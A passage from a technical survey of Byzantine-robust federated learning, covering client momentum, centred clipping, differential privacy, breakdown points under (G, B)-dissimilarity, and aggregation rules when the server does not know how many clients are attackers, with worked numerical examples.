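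### Small pushes, repeated every round

An attack that is harmless in one round can still do damage over many rounds. In the earlier case where one example in five is a 5 and the rest are 0, the best parameter is 1, and 20 honest clients who each draw one example produce on average 4 fives and 16 zeros per round. If instead 16 honest clients hold only zeros and 4 attackers always behave as if they had drawn a 5, the best parameter is 0. A server that uses only the current round receives about the same vectors in both cases, so it cannot determine whether to move towards 1 or stay at 0, and the next round does not help.

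A server that kept records could tell the difference, because in the first case the fives come from different clients each time, and in the second always from the same four. Karimireddy and colleagues prove the general result for every algorithm whose output stays the same if someone shuffles the clients' vectors within each round. That covers the medians, the trimmed mean, Krum and Bulyan. For any such algorithm there is a strongly convex problem on which the excess loss stays at or above the order of

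$$\frac{\alpha\sigma^2}{\mu},$$

where $\mu$ measures how sharply the loss curves upwards. In the example it is $0.2 \times 4/1 = 0.8$, before a constant factor. Larger batches lower this floor because they lower $\sigma^2$, but more rounds do not.

The theorem requires at least $4(1 + \log t)$ attackers for $t$ rounds. Some such condition is natural, because the number of fives varies by chance and the attackers have to be able to imitate that variation. With a natural logarithm, 4 attackers are enough for only one round, and 10,000 rounds take 41 attackers, which means 205 clients if 20% of them are attackers. So the theorem does not strictly apply to long runs with a handful of clients. But Karimireddy and colleagues saw the effect in experiments with 25 clients. Under an attack that shifts updates by a fraction of their standard deviation, every rule they tried lost much of its accuracy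 when it used no history.

If the attackers can change in every round, Karimireddy and colleagues note, the lower bound also covers algorithms that keep records.

### Client momentum

The usual way to keep records is to let the clients do it through momentum, the running average of gradients that each honest client sends:

$$m_t = (1-\beta)\,g_t + \beta\,m_{t-1}.$$

The average covers roughly the last $1/(1-\beta)$ rounds. Independent noise partly cancels in the average, but a push that the attackers repeat does not. In the example, with $\beta = 0.99$ and a model that hardly moves, the standard deviation of an honest client's vector falls from 2 to about 0.14. The attackers can still send anything, but the honest vectors now have far less scatter to hide an attack. With the trimmed mean and 4 attackers among 20 clients, the proven bound on the error falls from 3.3 to 0.23.

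The drawback is that a running average contains gradients from earlier versions of the model. The server therefore has to take smaller steps as the averaging window gets longer. With step size and window matched in this way, Karimireddy and colleagues prove that the squared gradient, averaged over $T$ rounds, is at most of the order of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{T}\left(\frac{1}{n} + \alpha\right)}.$$

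This goes to zero as $T$ grows, so the floor for memoryless rules no longer applies, but attackers still slow training. With 20 clients and 20% attackers, the bracket is 0.25 instead of the 0.05 it would be without attackers, so training needs about five times as many rounds to reach the same accuracy. With 1,000 clients it needs about 200 times as many, because without attackers the extra clients would average the noise away.

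Farhadkhani and colleagues prove convergence for any $f < n/2$ with several standard aggregation rules, including the medians, the trimmed mean and a variant of Krum. They assume only that the gradient noise has bounded variance and that the gradient changes smoothly. Their proof relies on the honest clients' momentums approaching one another during training.

### Centred clipping

Karimireddy and colleagues combine momentum with an aggregation rule that also uses the past. In centred clipping, the server starts from a reference point $v$, normally the previous round's aggregate. It measures how far each client's vector lies from $v$, shortens any difference longer than a radius $\tau$ to that length, and adds the average difference to $v$:

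$$v' = v + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i - v)\,\min\left(1, \frac{\tau}{\|x_i - v\|}\right).$$

Suppose that $v$ is 0.9 and $\tau$ is 0.5, 16 honest clients send 1, and 4 attackers send −29. The honest clients' differences from $v$ stay at 0.1, and the attackers' shrink from −29.9 to −0.5. The new aggregate is 0.88, while the plain mean would be −5. No attacker can move the result by more than $\tau/n$ in one step. The server computes $n$ distances, while Krum computes one for every pair of clients.

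One clipping step is also a sum, so Karimireddy and colleagues consider the rule compatible with secure aggregation. The clients would then have to clip their own vectors, and the server would need a way to check that the attackers had done so too.

The theory behind centred clipping is much weaker than its results. The proof covers attacker shares of up to 10% and bounds the squared error by $4000\,\alpha\rho^2$ plus a term that depends on the starting point. With 2 attackers among 20 clients, the first term alone is $400\rho^2$, whereas the trimmed mean's coefficient gives about $0.4\rho^2$. Karimireddy and colleagues did not try to optimise the constants. The server also has to know the variance of the gradients to set $\tau$, a requirement that Farhadkhani and colleagues call impractical.

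In the experiments, 25 clients, usually including 5 attackers, trained an image classifier under four kinds of attack. Momentum generally improved every rule, and centred clipping did best in almost every test, including the one with 11 attackers. Its accuracy changed little as the clipping radius varied from 0.1 to 1,000, so needing to know the variance seems less of a problem in practice.

### Variance reduction and the 2026 refinements

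A client can correct its running average for the movement of the model. In momentum-based variance reduction, it computes the gradient on the same batch twice, once for the new model and once for the previous one, and uses the difference to bring the old average up to date:

$$m_t = g(w_t) + (1-a)\left(m_{t-1} - g(w_{t-1})\right).$$

Here $a$ corresponds to $1-\beta$. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that the squared gradient falls as $T^{-2/3}$ with variance reduction, compared with $T^{-1/2}$ for plain momentum. Halving the length of the gradient therefore takes 8 times as many rounds with variance reduction and 16 times as many with plain momentum. However, variance reduction doubles the computation in each round and requires the loss on each example to be smooth.

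In *Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication*, Li, Liu and Yi (2026) have clients take a running average of the running average. For long averaging windows, this halves the variance again. Clients send only the largest changes since the previous round to save communication. Without large batches, the method needs on the order of $\epsilon^{-4}$ rounds to reduce the gradient's length to $\epsilon$, and a version with variance reduction needs on the order of $\epsilon^{-3}$. If the clients' data are alike, no error remains in the end.

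These exponents match those of Karimireddy and colleagues, so the progress is in combining the methods with compression, and Li, Liu and Yi claim an improvement there only for the non-asymptotic regime. In their comparison, the main noise term grows with $(\kappa+1)^{3/2}$ for double momentum and with $\kappa$ for an earlier compressed method with single momentum. With $\kappa = 2.67$ these factors are 7.0 and 2.7, which favours the older method when the target is very strict.

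### Noise added for privacy

Clients sometimes add noise on purpose to protect privacy. An algorithm is differentially private if changing one person's data changes the probability of any given output by at most a factor of $e^{\varepsilon_p}$, plus a small allowance $\delta_p$. Smaller values of both mean stronger privacy. In the local version, each client limits the length of its gradient and adds random noise before sending it, so even the server does not see the original.

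The noise that clients add for privacy makes honest gradients differ more from one another. If the gradient has length 1 and a client adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each of 199,210 parameters, the noise vector has a length of about 4.5, while Krum's condition would allow a length of only 0.1. Momentum averages this noise too, but clients reveal some information about their data in every round, so a longer run needs more noise per round for the same overall privacy.

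Islamov, Malinovsky and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust and Differentially Private Federated Optimization under Weaker Assumptions*, point out that several proofs combining privacy and robustness assume that no gradient exceeds a fixed length, while others need, for example, an extra dataset on the server. The first assumption fails even for the loss $\frac{1}{2}(w-a)^2$, because its gradient keeps growing as $w$ moves away from $a$. Their method, which uses double momentum and clipping, needs neither the limit nor the dataset, but it requires gradient noise with light tails. Their error bound has one term for privacy, one for the attackers, and a joint term equal to the privacy term times $\sqrt{\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ is the share of attackers. At 20% attackers, the joint term is about 45% of the privacy term.

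*Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy* asks how small the combined error can be. User-level privacy protects a client's whole dataset, so the output must hardly change if one client's data are replaced entirely. For $d$ parameters, the paper proves that the expected squared gradient of the honest loss is at least of the order of

$$\frac{f}{n}\,G^2 + \left(1+\frac{f}{n}\right)\frac{d\,G^2\log(1/\delta_p)}{\varepsilon_p^2\,(n-f)^2}.$$

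Here $G^2$ is the constant term in the bound on how much honest clients' gradients can differ, and the theorem requires it to be positive. If the clients' full gradients were identical, swapping one client's data would change nothing, leaving nothing to hide. The number of examples per client does not appear, because in the worst case a client holds many copies of the same example.

Suppose 10,000 clients, 20% of them attackers, train a model with 199,210 parameters, with $\varepsilon_p = 0.5$ and $\delta_p = 10^{-6}$. Leaving out constant factors, the attacker term is $0.2\,G^2$, the privacy term is $0.17\,G^2$, and the joint term is $0.03\,G^2$. With 100,000 clients, the privacy term falls to $0.0017\,G^2$ and the attacker term does not change.

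The factor $1 + f/n$ in the joint term always lies between 1 and 1.5, and the bound ignores constant factors. The theorem therefore does not establish that requiring both robustness and privacy adds substantially more error than the sum of what each adds alone.

The theorem covers every distributed algorithm with user-level privacy, no matter who adds the noise. It assumes that attackers learn about honest data only from what the server publishes. The lower bound also holds for the omniscient attacker, who knows more and can do at least as much harm. Both $\varepsilon_p$ and $\delta_p$ must be below 1, and $\delta_p$ must lie within a range that depends on the number of honest clients.

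The paper's algorithm, ByzULDP, relies on a trusted server that sees every update and adds noise after aggregation. It matches the bound for strongly convex losses, up to constants and a factor that depends on how unevenly the loss curves. The proof also requires a limit on how fast the differences between clients grow with the gradient. Honest clients clip their gradients and send momentums. The server mixes each client's vector with the previous private aggregate, then applies the trimmed mean. Only the new part of the mixture needs protection, so the server can add less noise. Without the mixing, the privacy error in the bound would grow with the number of rounds until the guarantee was useless.

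For non-convex losses, such as those of neural networks, the algorithm's guarantee does not fully match the lower bound. The attackers' term matches, but the privacy term appears under a square root in the guarantee. If the other factors are 1, a privacy term of 0.0017 in the lower bound becomes about 0.04 in the guarantee. The tests used neural networks, with 250 attackers among 1,000 clients who each held two classes of images. Of the four robust rules tested within ByzULDP, only the trimmed mean and centred clipping reached a useful accuracy once the server added noise, and the trimmed mean did better.

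## How do differences between clients' data lower the tolerable share of attackers?

If honest clients hold different data, a share of attackers well below one half can defeat any algorithm. In *Robust Distributed Learning*, Allouah and colleagues put the limit at $1/(2+B^2)$, where $B$ measures how unevenly the honest clients' losses change when the model changes.

### An unusual client looks like an attacker

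Suppose 20 hospitals train a model, and the server expects up to 4 attackers. Sixteen hospitals send similar gradients and four send very different ones. The four may be attackers, or they may be children's hospitals while the other 16 treat adults. If the server discards their gradients, the model may work badly for children. If it keeps them, four attackers can have the same influence by sending gradients like those of children's hospitals.

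Momentum does not average away the differences between clients' data, because a children's hospital, for example, differs from the other hospitals in the same way in every round. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) bounds the gap between a client's expected momentum and the honest average. However long the averaging window is, the bound levels off at the size of the difference between the clients' full gradients.

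### G-dissimilarity and (G, B)-dissimilarity

Most proofs limit these differences with a single constant. Honest clients satisfy $G$-dissimilarity if, for every $w$,

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{H}|} \sum_{i \in \mathcal{H}} \|\nabla L_i(w) - \nabla L_{\mathcal{H}}(w)\|^2 \le G^2.$$

The left side is the spread of the honest gradients. If client $i$ has the loss $\frac{1}{2}(w-a_i)^2$, its gradient is $w - a_i$, so the spread is the same at every $w$ and the condition holds.

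The assumption that a constant $G^2$ bounds the spread of honest clients' gradients can fail even for least-squares regression with two honest clients and no attackers. Suppose the model predicts a number $y$ as $wx$, with the loss $\frac{1}{2}(wx - y)^2$. Client 1 has one example, $x = 1$ and $y = 0$, so its gradient is $w$. Client 2 has one example, $x = 0$ and $y = 1$, so its prediction and gradient are 0 for every $w$. The average gradient is $w/2$, and the spread, or mean squared distance from that average, is $w^2/4$, which exceeds any constant $G^2$ when $w$ is large enough.

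Under $(G, B)$-dissimilarity, the spread may grow with the gradient of the honest loss:

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{H}|} \sum_{i \in \mathcal{H}} \|\nabla L_i(w) - \nabla L_{\mathcal{H}}(w)\|^2 \le G^2 + B^2 \|\nabla L_{\mathcal{H}}(w)\|^2.$$

In the example, the square of the average gradient is also $w^2/4$, so the condition holds with $G = 0$ and $B = 1$. At the best model the last term is zero, so $G$ has to cover any remaining differences between the clients' gradients. $B$ covers differences that appear only as the model moves away from that point, because some clients' losses rise steeply and others hardly change.

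Allouah and colleagues show that if every client's loss is convex and smooth, the condition usually holds with

$$B^2 = \frac{2L_{\max}}{\mu} - 1,$$

where $L_{\max}$ is the steepest curvature of any honest client's loss and $\mu$ is a lower limit on how sharply the honest loss curves upwards. This value can be too high. In the example it gives $B^2 = 3$, although 1 is enough.

### The breakdown point

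The theorem of Allouah and colleagues concerns honest losses that are smooth and strongly convex. If all that the server can assume about the clients' differences is $(G, B)$-dissimilarity with $G > 0$, an algorithm can have a guarantee only if

$$\frac{f}{n} < \frac{1}{2+B^2}.$$

Below that share, no algorithm can guarantee a squared gradient of the honest loss smaller than

$$\frac{1}{4} \cdot \frac{f}{n - (2+B^2)f} \, G^2.$$

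For the excess loss, the factor $1/4$ becomes $1/(8\mu)$. With $B = 0$, the breakdown point is one half, which is the limit for any method that returns a single model without extra information. The table gives the values for 20 clients.

| $B^2$ | Breakdown point | Most attackers among 20 | Smallest squared gradient an algorithm can guarantee with 4 attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 9 | $G^2/12$ |
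| 1 | 1/3 | 6 | $G^2/8$ |
| 2 | 1/4 | 4 | $G^2/4$ |
| 3 | 1/5 | 3 | no bound |
| 8 | 1/10 | 1 | no bound |

The unavoidable error rises quickly near the limit. With $B^2 = 2$, it is $0.016\,G^2$ for one attacker, $0.042\,G^2$ for two, $0.094\,G^2$ for three and $0.25\,G^2$ for four. With five attackers, the denominator is zero.

### Two situations that look the same to the server

The proof describes one set of clients that fits two different stories about who is honest. For 4 attackers among 20 clients, with $G = 1$, $B^2 = 2$ and $\mu = 1$, the construction of Allouah and colleagues gives these losses:

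- Clients 1 to 4 have the loss $\frac{3}{2}(w - \frac{4}{3})^2$.
- Clients 5 to 16 have the loss $\frac{1}{6}w^2$.
- Clients 17 to 20 have the loss $\frac{3}{2}w^2$.

The honest loss has its minimum at $w = 1$ if clients 17 to 20 are the attackers, and at $w = 0$ if clients 1 to 4 are. The attackers follow the protocol on invented data, so the server receives the same vectors in both cases. Whatever $w$ it returns is at least 0.5 away from one of the two minima, and in that case the squared gradient of the honest loss at $w$ is at least 0.25, which is $G^2/4$.

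The proof must also check that the honest clients satisfy $(G, B)$-dissimilarity in both cases, since otherwise the server could rule out one case. In the first case, at $w = 0$, four honest clients have the gradient −4 and twelve have 0. The average is −1 and the spread is 3, which is the maximum permitted, $1 + 2 \times 1$.

The twelve clients in the middle limit the damage. They pull $w$ weakly towards 0, and $B$ determines how weak that pull may be. If they exerted no pull, four honest clients would send some gradient $a$ and twelve would send a gradient of 0. The average would then be $a/4$ and the spread $3a^2/16$, three times the squared average. A $B^2$ of 2 does not allow that once $a$ is large, so the twelve must exert some pull, and the two minima cannot lie far apart.

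With five attackers, two groups of five have a preference and ten clients are in the middle. If those ten are indifferent, the average of the 15 honest gradients is $a/3$ and the spread is $2a^2/9$, exactly twice the squared average, which $B^2 = 2$ allows. The ten clients then contribute nothing to the decision, and the server is back at five clients against five, with no limit on the error. In general, indifferent honest clients produce a spread of $(n-2f)/f$ times the squared average, and this is within the permitted $B^2$ exactly when $f/n \ge 1/(2+B^2)$. (Allouah and colleagues use nearly indifferent clients, which leads to the same limit.)

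Attackers therefore need to match in number only the honest clients whose data are informative about a parameter. A hospital with no patients who take a certain drug is like client 2 in the regression example, because its data provide no information about that drug's parameter.

### Redundancy and the exact answer

Indifferent clients also determine whether the server can find the exact minimum of the honest loss. In *Fault-Tolerance in Distributed Optimization*, Gupta and Vaidya (2020) call the condition for this "redundancy". Liu and colleagues describe it for 20 clients, 4 of them attackers, where any 12 clients must together have the same minimisers as any 16 clients that include them.

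Suppose all honest clients agree on the best value of some parameter, but only 8 of the 20 clients have data relevant to it. The other 12 clients' data fit any value equally well, so the condition fails. If four of the 8 are attackers, the server again has four honest clients against four attackers. If 9 clients have relevant data, any 12 clients include at least one of them, and at least 5 of the 9 are honest. In general, every parameter needs at least $2f + 1$ clients with relevant data.

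Redundancy implies that every honest client's gradient is zero at the best model, so attackers have no disagreement to exploit there. But the case of the 8 clients shows that agreement at the best model is not enough. Allouah and colleagues point out that earlier guarantees, including one by Gupta and Vaidya, already limited the attacker share according to how unevenly the losses curve, and their own theorem explains why some such limit is necessary.

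### How close known rules come

The matching upper bound uses the robustness coefficient $\kappa$, which limits an aggregation rule's squared error to $\kappa$ times the honest spread. If $g$ is the honest average gradient, the squared error is at most $\kappa G^2 + \kappa B^2 \|g\|^2$. A step of gradient descent with a suitable learning rate is certain to lower the honest loss as long as this is smaller than $\|g\|^2$, which means as long as

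$$\|g\|^2 > \frac{\kappa G^2}{1 - \kappa B^2}.$$

Allouah and colleagues prove that the squared gradient, averaged over the rounds, exceeds the right side by at most a term that vanishes as the number of rounds grows. The proof requires $\kappa B^2 < 1$. Otherwise, the permitted error is at least as large as the gradient itself, however far the model is from its best parameters.

The smallest $\kappa$ any rule can have is $f/(n-2f)$. A rule with that value would work for every attacker share below $1/(2+B^2)$, and its error would be at most four times the lower bound. With 4 attackers among 20 clients and $B^2 = 2$, the lower bound is $G^2/4$ and the rule's error would be at most $G^2$.

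In 2023, Allouah and colleagues knew of no rule that attains this value. The trimmed mean has a proven $\kappa$ of 2.67 for 4 attackers among 20 clients, so its guarantee holds only if $B^2$ is below 0.375. With $B^2 = 2$, its guarantee covers one attacker, although the theorem does not rule out tolerating four. Nearest-neighbour mixing before the trimmed mean gives the right order of error when attackers are few, but with 20 clients its proven coefficient is 0.57 even for one attacker, slightly too large for a guarantee at $B^2 = 2$. These rules may tolerate more attackers than has been proven, since the exact coefficient of the trimmed mean is still unknown.

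Attackers also slow the guaranteed progress per round by the factor $1 - \kappa B^2$, so with $\kappa = 1/3$ and $B^2 = 2$ the guarantee takes about three times as many rounds as without attackers. Allouah and colleagues also saw a slowdown in their experiments, but whether it is unavoidable is an open question.

### Ten clients with one digit each

To see where aggregation rules fail in practice, Allouah and colleagues gave each of ten honest clients images of a single handwritten digit and added 1 to 9 attackers that flipped the sign of their gradients. The clients trained a logistic regression, a classifier without hidden layers, for 500 rounds. The server applied nearest-neighbour mixing and then the trimmed mean, Krum, the coordinate-wise median or the geometric median.

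All four combinations failed to converge once more than a quarter of the clients were attackers. Adding a fourth attacker raised the share above a quarter, from 23% (three of 13 clients) to 29% (four of 14). Someone relying on a guarantee that held up to one half would not have expected these failures.

The theorem gives a breakdown point of one quarter when $B^2 = 2$, but the experiment does not establish that $B^2$ was 2. In a separate comparison, Allouah and colleagues estimated $G$ and $B$ from the gradients at 101 points on a line between the best model and a very distant one. They searched only values of $B^2$ up to $(n-2f)/f$, where the bound becomes infinite, so their estimate could never put the breakdown point below the attacker share being tested. The experiment's result fits the theorem, but the rules may also have failed because their coefficients are worse than the best possible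 one.

The new condition makes the bounds more useful. On the same digit data, the error bound with $G$ alone was vastly larger than the bound with both constants. In a regression task with 20 honest clients, each holding a single data point, the new bound followed the shape of the measured error. But once the share of attackers exceeded a quarter, the bound was higher than the loss of the untrained model and therefore uninformative.

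### The earlier bound, and averaging in buckets

*Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* gives a lower bound on the error of order $(f/n)\,G^2$ under $G$-dissimilarity alone. The theorem of Allouah and colleagues includes this bound as the case $B = 0$. The proof of the bound needs only equally steep losses and relies on the same ambiguity as the lower bound on $\kappa$. Equally steep losses cannot bring the breakdown point below one half, because no client's loss is flat.

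Bucketing reduces the spread by applying a robust rule to the averages of random groups of clients. Some secure-averaging schemes also do this, but for a different purpose. With buckets of two, the spread roughly halves on average, but Allouah and colleagues point out in *Fixing by Mixing* that it may not shrink in a given round. If 10 clients send 0, 10 send 2, and chance pairs every client with one that sent the same number, the averages differ as much as the original vectors did. Attackers can wait for such rounds. Each attacker can also corrupt the average of its whole bucket, so buckets of two can lower a rule's breakdown point from one half to one quarter, as Wang, Sheng and colleagues (2026) note in *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data*.

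Wang and colleagues also examine centred clipping, which shortens vectors that lie too far from a reference point. They prove that it tolerates any attacker share below one half, whereas the original proof covered shares only up to 10%. But its output is biased when honest clients' data differ. If all attackers push in one direction and the clipping radius is large enough to leave honest vectors unchanged, the squared error settles at $f/(n-2f)$ times the honest spread. With 4 attackers among 20 clients, that is a third of the spread, and no rule can guarantee a smaller error for every set of vectors.

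Clipping lets attackers cause this error with vectors of any length. Wang and colleagues propose ignoring vectors outside the radius instead. Suppose the reference point is the true honest mean, the honest spread is 1 and the radius is 2. Four attackers at a distance of 100 move the clipped result by 0.4 in one step but have no effect under the new rule. At a distance just under 2, they move the result by almost 0.4 under either rule. The analysis assumes a fixed $G$, so it does not address the lower breakdown point that comes with $B$.

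### If no single client stands far apart

A limit on the average difference between clients still allows a few honest clients to be far from the rest. Suppose one of 100 clients is an attacker. One of the 99 honest clients can be about $10G$ away from the others before the average squared difference reaches $G^2$. Discarding that client moves the honest mean by about $0.1\,G$, which gives a squared error of about $0.01\,G^2$, or $f/n$ times $G^2$.

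Murata, Niwa and colleagues (2024), in *Simple Minimax Optimal Byzantine Robust Algorithm for Nonconvex Objectives*, assume instead that no honest gradient is further than $G_{\max}$ from the honest average. If $G_{\max}$ equals $G$, the same client can move the mean by only about $0.01\,G$, and the squared error falls to $0.0001\,G^2$. They prove that the best possible error under this assumption is of the order of

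$$\left(\frac{f}{n}\right)^2 G_{\max}^2,$$

and that a simple method reaches it. The server keeps a client's momentum only if at least half of all the momentums lie within a radius $\tau$ of it, and then averages those it has kept. If $\tau$ is large enough that every honest client passes, an attacker who passes as well has an honest client within reach and so lies at most $2\tau$ from the honest mean. All attackers together can therefore move the average by at most $2\tau f/n$.

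Which bound is better depends on how the clients differ. The new bound is smaller, up to constants, when $f/n \le (G/G_{\max})^2$. If 15 honest clients send 0 and one sends 16, the squared ratio is 1/15, so with 20 clients the condition allows one attacker. If each client instead holds two random classes of images, no client is an outlier and the ratio is much closer to 1. Murata and colleagues measured $G_{\max}/G$ at roughly 1 to 3 for several neural networks, which puts the limit on the share of attackers between roughly 11% and 100%.

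In Murata and colleagues' test on small colour photographs, with 3 attackers among 20 clients, their method kept 82.8% accuracy under the worst of five attacks, compared with 40.6% for Krum with bucketing, the next best, and 22.7% for centred clipping. The test suits their method because each honest client held half shuffled and half sorted images, so no client was an outlier. They also chose $\tau$ separately for each model and dataset, and acknowledge that centred clipping may do better if one client's data are very unusual.

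### Can more data or personal models remove the error?

Two papers from 2026 study what determines $G$ and $B$. Toso, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *On the Gradient Heterogeneity Dynamics of Adversarially Robust Federated Regression*, study regression in which each honest client $i$ has its own true parameters $\theta_i$ and draws $\tau$ fresh examples in every round. For linear regression, they find that $B^2$ shrinks in proportion to $1/\tau$. With enough examples per round, $\kappa B^2 < 1$ therefore holds for any fixed $\kappa$, and the guarantee extends to any attacker share below one half.

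This does not contradict the breakdown point $1/(2+B^2)$, because Toso and colleagues assume that all honest clients' inputs are uncorrelated and have the same scale. With unlimited data, every honest loss would then be equally steep, so $B = 0$. The client with $x = 0$ in the two-client example violates this assumption, as do the indifferent clients in the impossibility proof.

They mention that clients can rescale their inputs to meet the assumption. But if each client does this separately, clients that had the same best parameters may end up with different ones. Suppose two clients have data with $y = 3x$, and their inputs have typical sizes 1 and 2. After each client divides its inputs by their typical size, the slopes are 3 and 6, so the difference in steepness has become a difference in the best parameters.

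That second kind of difference stays in the bound however many examples the clients draw, as $\kappa$ times the average squared distance between the honest clients' true parameters. The number of examples needed grows with the fourth power of the maximum length of an input vector, and under the scaling assumption the squared length averages $d$, the number of inputs. With 100 inputs, each client therefore needs more than 10,000 fresh examples per round, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors.

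In *Byzantine-Robust Federated Representation Learning*, Toso, Anderson and colleagues (2026) remove the remaining term by giving up the single shared model. Each client keeps its own last layer, called a head, and the server aggregates only the gradients for the earlier layers, which form the shared representation. Suppose the outcome is $x_1 + 2x_2$ for one group of clients and $3(x_1 + 2x_2)$ for another. A single linear model cannot fit both groups, because one needs the parameters $(1, 2)$ and the other $(3, 6)$. With personal heads, both groups can share the representation $x_1 + 2x_2$ and fit their data by multiplying it by 1 or 3.

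At the right representation, honest clients then change the shared part only because of noise. Toso and colleagues prove that the error in the shared part shrinks towards zero with more rounds and more examples, and that differences between clients add no lasting error. The lower bounds of Karimireddy and Allouah do not apply, because they are for a single model used by all clients. Attackers also cannot alter honest clients' heads, because these never leave the clients.

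The proof requires clients to fit their heads exactly in every round, on examples separate from those they use for the shared gradients. It also requires $\kappa$ to stay below a threshold that depends on the problem, which still limits the share of attackers. Finally, one shared representation must suit every honest client. If some hospitals needed a different one, their gradients for the shared layers would differ from the other clients' even at the best parameters, and attackers could again pass for unusual honest clients.

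## What if the server does not know how many attackers take part in a round?

Most aggregation rules need a setting $\hat f$, the server's guess of how many attackers the rule must withstand. If the guess is too low, attackers can control the result, and if it is too high, the model can lose accuracy even when nobody attacks. When the server draws new clients in every round, the number of attackers also changes, so $\hat f$ has to be high enough for rounds that happen to include unusually many.

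### Guessing too low

The trimmed mean, which drops the $\hat f$ largest and the $\hat f$ smallest values of each parameter, can have an arbitrarily large error if there is even one more attacker than the server expects. Suppose 16 honest clients send 1 and 4 attackers send −29, but the server expects only 3 attackers. It drops three of the −29s and three of the 1s, and the remaining 14 values average −1.14. If the attackers send −2,900 instead, the average is −206. The honest clients all send the same value in both cases, so their spread is zero and no multiple of it can bound the error.

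*Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* proves that training can fail in the same way. For any guess $\hat f$ below the true number of attackers, there is a rule that withstands $\hat f$ attackers and a set of smooth honest losses for which the honest loss grows without limit, whatever the starting model and constant learning rate. Not every rule fails like this. The coordinate-wise median, for example, does not use $\hat f$ and withstands any minority of attackers.

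The same paper tested the trimmed mean on ten classes of small colour photographs, with 16 clients, 4 of which were attackers that sent random noise. It tried every guess from 0 to 7 for the number of attackers. The table gives some of the accuracies in per cent.

| $\hat f$ | No attackers, very uneven data | No attackers, nearly even data | 4 attackers, very uneven data | 4 attackers, nearly even data |
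|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.6 | 80.2 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 3 | 51.9 | 78.3 | 11.5 | 25.7 |
| 4 | 48.5 | 77.9 | 54.6 | 75.8 |
| 7 | 43.4 | 77.9 | 43.7 | 74.0 |

With ten classes, random guessing gives 10% accuracy. When the server assumed 3 attackers instead of 4, accuracy fell by 43 to 50 percentage points, even though noise is a crude attack. Assuming 7 lowered accuracy by 11 points on very uneven data and by 2 points on nearly even data.

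With $\hat f = 4$ and very uneven data, the model did better with 4 attackers than with none. A likely reason is that the rule always drops eight values per parameter, and without attackers all eight come from honest clients. When attackers send noise, about four of the eight are theirs.

### Guessing too high

Suppose the server prepares for $\hat f$ attackers among $n$ clients, and $\hat f$ clients send 1 while the others send 0. The rule has to return 0, because the clients that sent 1 might all be attackers, and the rest agree perfectly. In reality there are only $f$ attackers, and they are among those who sent 0. The honest group then has $\hat f$ ones and $n - f - \hat f$ zeros. Dividing the squared error by the spread of this group gives a floor for the robustness coefficient:

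$$\kappa \ge \frac{\hat f}{n - f - \hat f}.$$

With 20 clients, 4 attackers and a correct guess of $\hat f = 4$, the floor is 0.33. If the server sets $\hat f = 9$ to be safe, the floor rises to 1.29. This is the case in the earlier example of 9 ones and 11 zeros, where both medians return 0 and the honest mean is 0.5625. If nobody attacks and the server still assumes 9 attackers, the floor is 0.82, whereas the plain mean would make no error.

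The server cannot avoid this floor by choosing a rule without a setting, because the floor applies to every rule that has a finite $\kappa$ against $\hat f$ attackers. The coordinate-wise median has a finite $\kappa$ against 9 attackers among 20 clients, so the floor for $\hat f = 9$ always applies to it. Without attackers, its coefficient equals that floor, 0.82. The trimmed mean also meets its floor when there are no attackers, with a coefficient of 0.25 for $\hat f = 4$.

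*Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* shows that, in the general case, the error of Krum after nearest-neighbour mixing is at most 84 times the lower bound. This establishes how the error grows with $\hat f$, but a factor of 84 is too loose to be of much use for a system with 20 clients.

The floor carries over to training, where it multiplies the dissimilarity $G^2$ of the honest clients' data. The proof uses $\hat f$ clients whose losses are lowest at −1 and others whose losses are lowest at 0. A robust rule ignores the smaller group, so the model settles at 0 unless the learning rate keeps it from settling. This fits the experiment, in which overestimating the number of attackers did harm only when the data were very uneven. It also means that the harm falls on clients with unusual data.

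### Rules that need no guess

Murata and colleagues' momentum screening averages only the momentums that have at least half of all momentums within a radius $\tau$. None of its settings depends on the number of attackers. In the example of 9 ones and 11 zeros, all 20 vectors pass when $\tau = 1$, and the result is 0.45. The squared error is 0.05 times the honest spread, far below the floor for $\hat f = 9$. If there are no attackers and $\tau$ is large enough, the method returns the plain mean.

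The floor does not apply to momentum screening because it has no finite $\kappa$. If 16 honest clients send 1 and 4 attackers send 2, all 20 clients pass the screen again and the result is 1.2, even though the honest clients all agree. The error is at most $2\tau f/n$, which is 0.4 here, so the bound depends on $\tau$ and on the actual number of attackers.

The server therefore needs to know how far apart honest momentums can lie, instead of how many attackers there are. If $\tau$ is too large, the attackers' possible influence grows in proportion. If it is too small, the server discards honest clients, and if their momentums form three groups further than $\tau$ apart, it may have no vectors left to average. The theory also requires a limit on the gradient noise, because $\tau$ has to start large and shrink as momentum averages out the noise.

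Murata and colleagues started with a radius of about 100 and lowered it towards a final value that they chose for each model and dataset. They kept the same schedule for attacker shares from 5% to 45%, and the method consistently beat centred clipping, whose radius should in theory depend on the share. This supports the claim that the settings need not depend on the share of attackers, but it does not show how a server would find the final radius without testing several. The method also needs a round of communication for every gradient step, which is demanding for phones.

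Parsa and colleagues let the server learn each client's weight together with the model. They look for parameters $w$ and weights $p_i$ that minimise

$$\sum_{i=1}^n p_i L_i(w),$$

where the weights add up to 1, none exceeds a cap $t$, and at most $s$ of them are above zero. Each training step works as follows:

1. The clients send their gradients for the current model.
2. The server takes a trial step with the old weights and sends the trial model to the clients.
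3. The clients report their loss and gradient for the trial model.
4. The server raises a client's weight if its gradient from step 1 agrees with the weighted average of the new gradients, and lowers it in proportion to the reported loss.
5. The server keeps the $s$ largest weights, adjusts them to respect the cap, and takes the real step with them.

Choosing the limits $s$ and $t$ still requires a guess about the number of attackers, though a looser one. With 20 clients, $s = 16$ and $t = 1/16$, the server must exclude 4 clients and weight the others equally. With $t = 0.1$, it can exclude anywhere from 4 to 10 clients, and the number can change during training.

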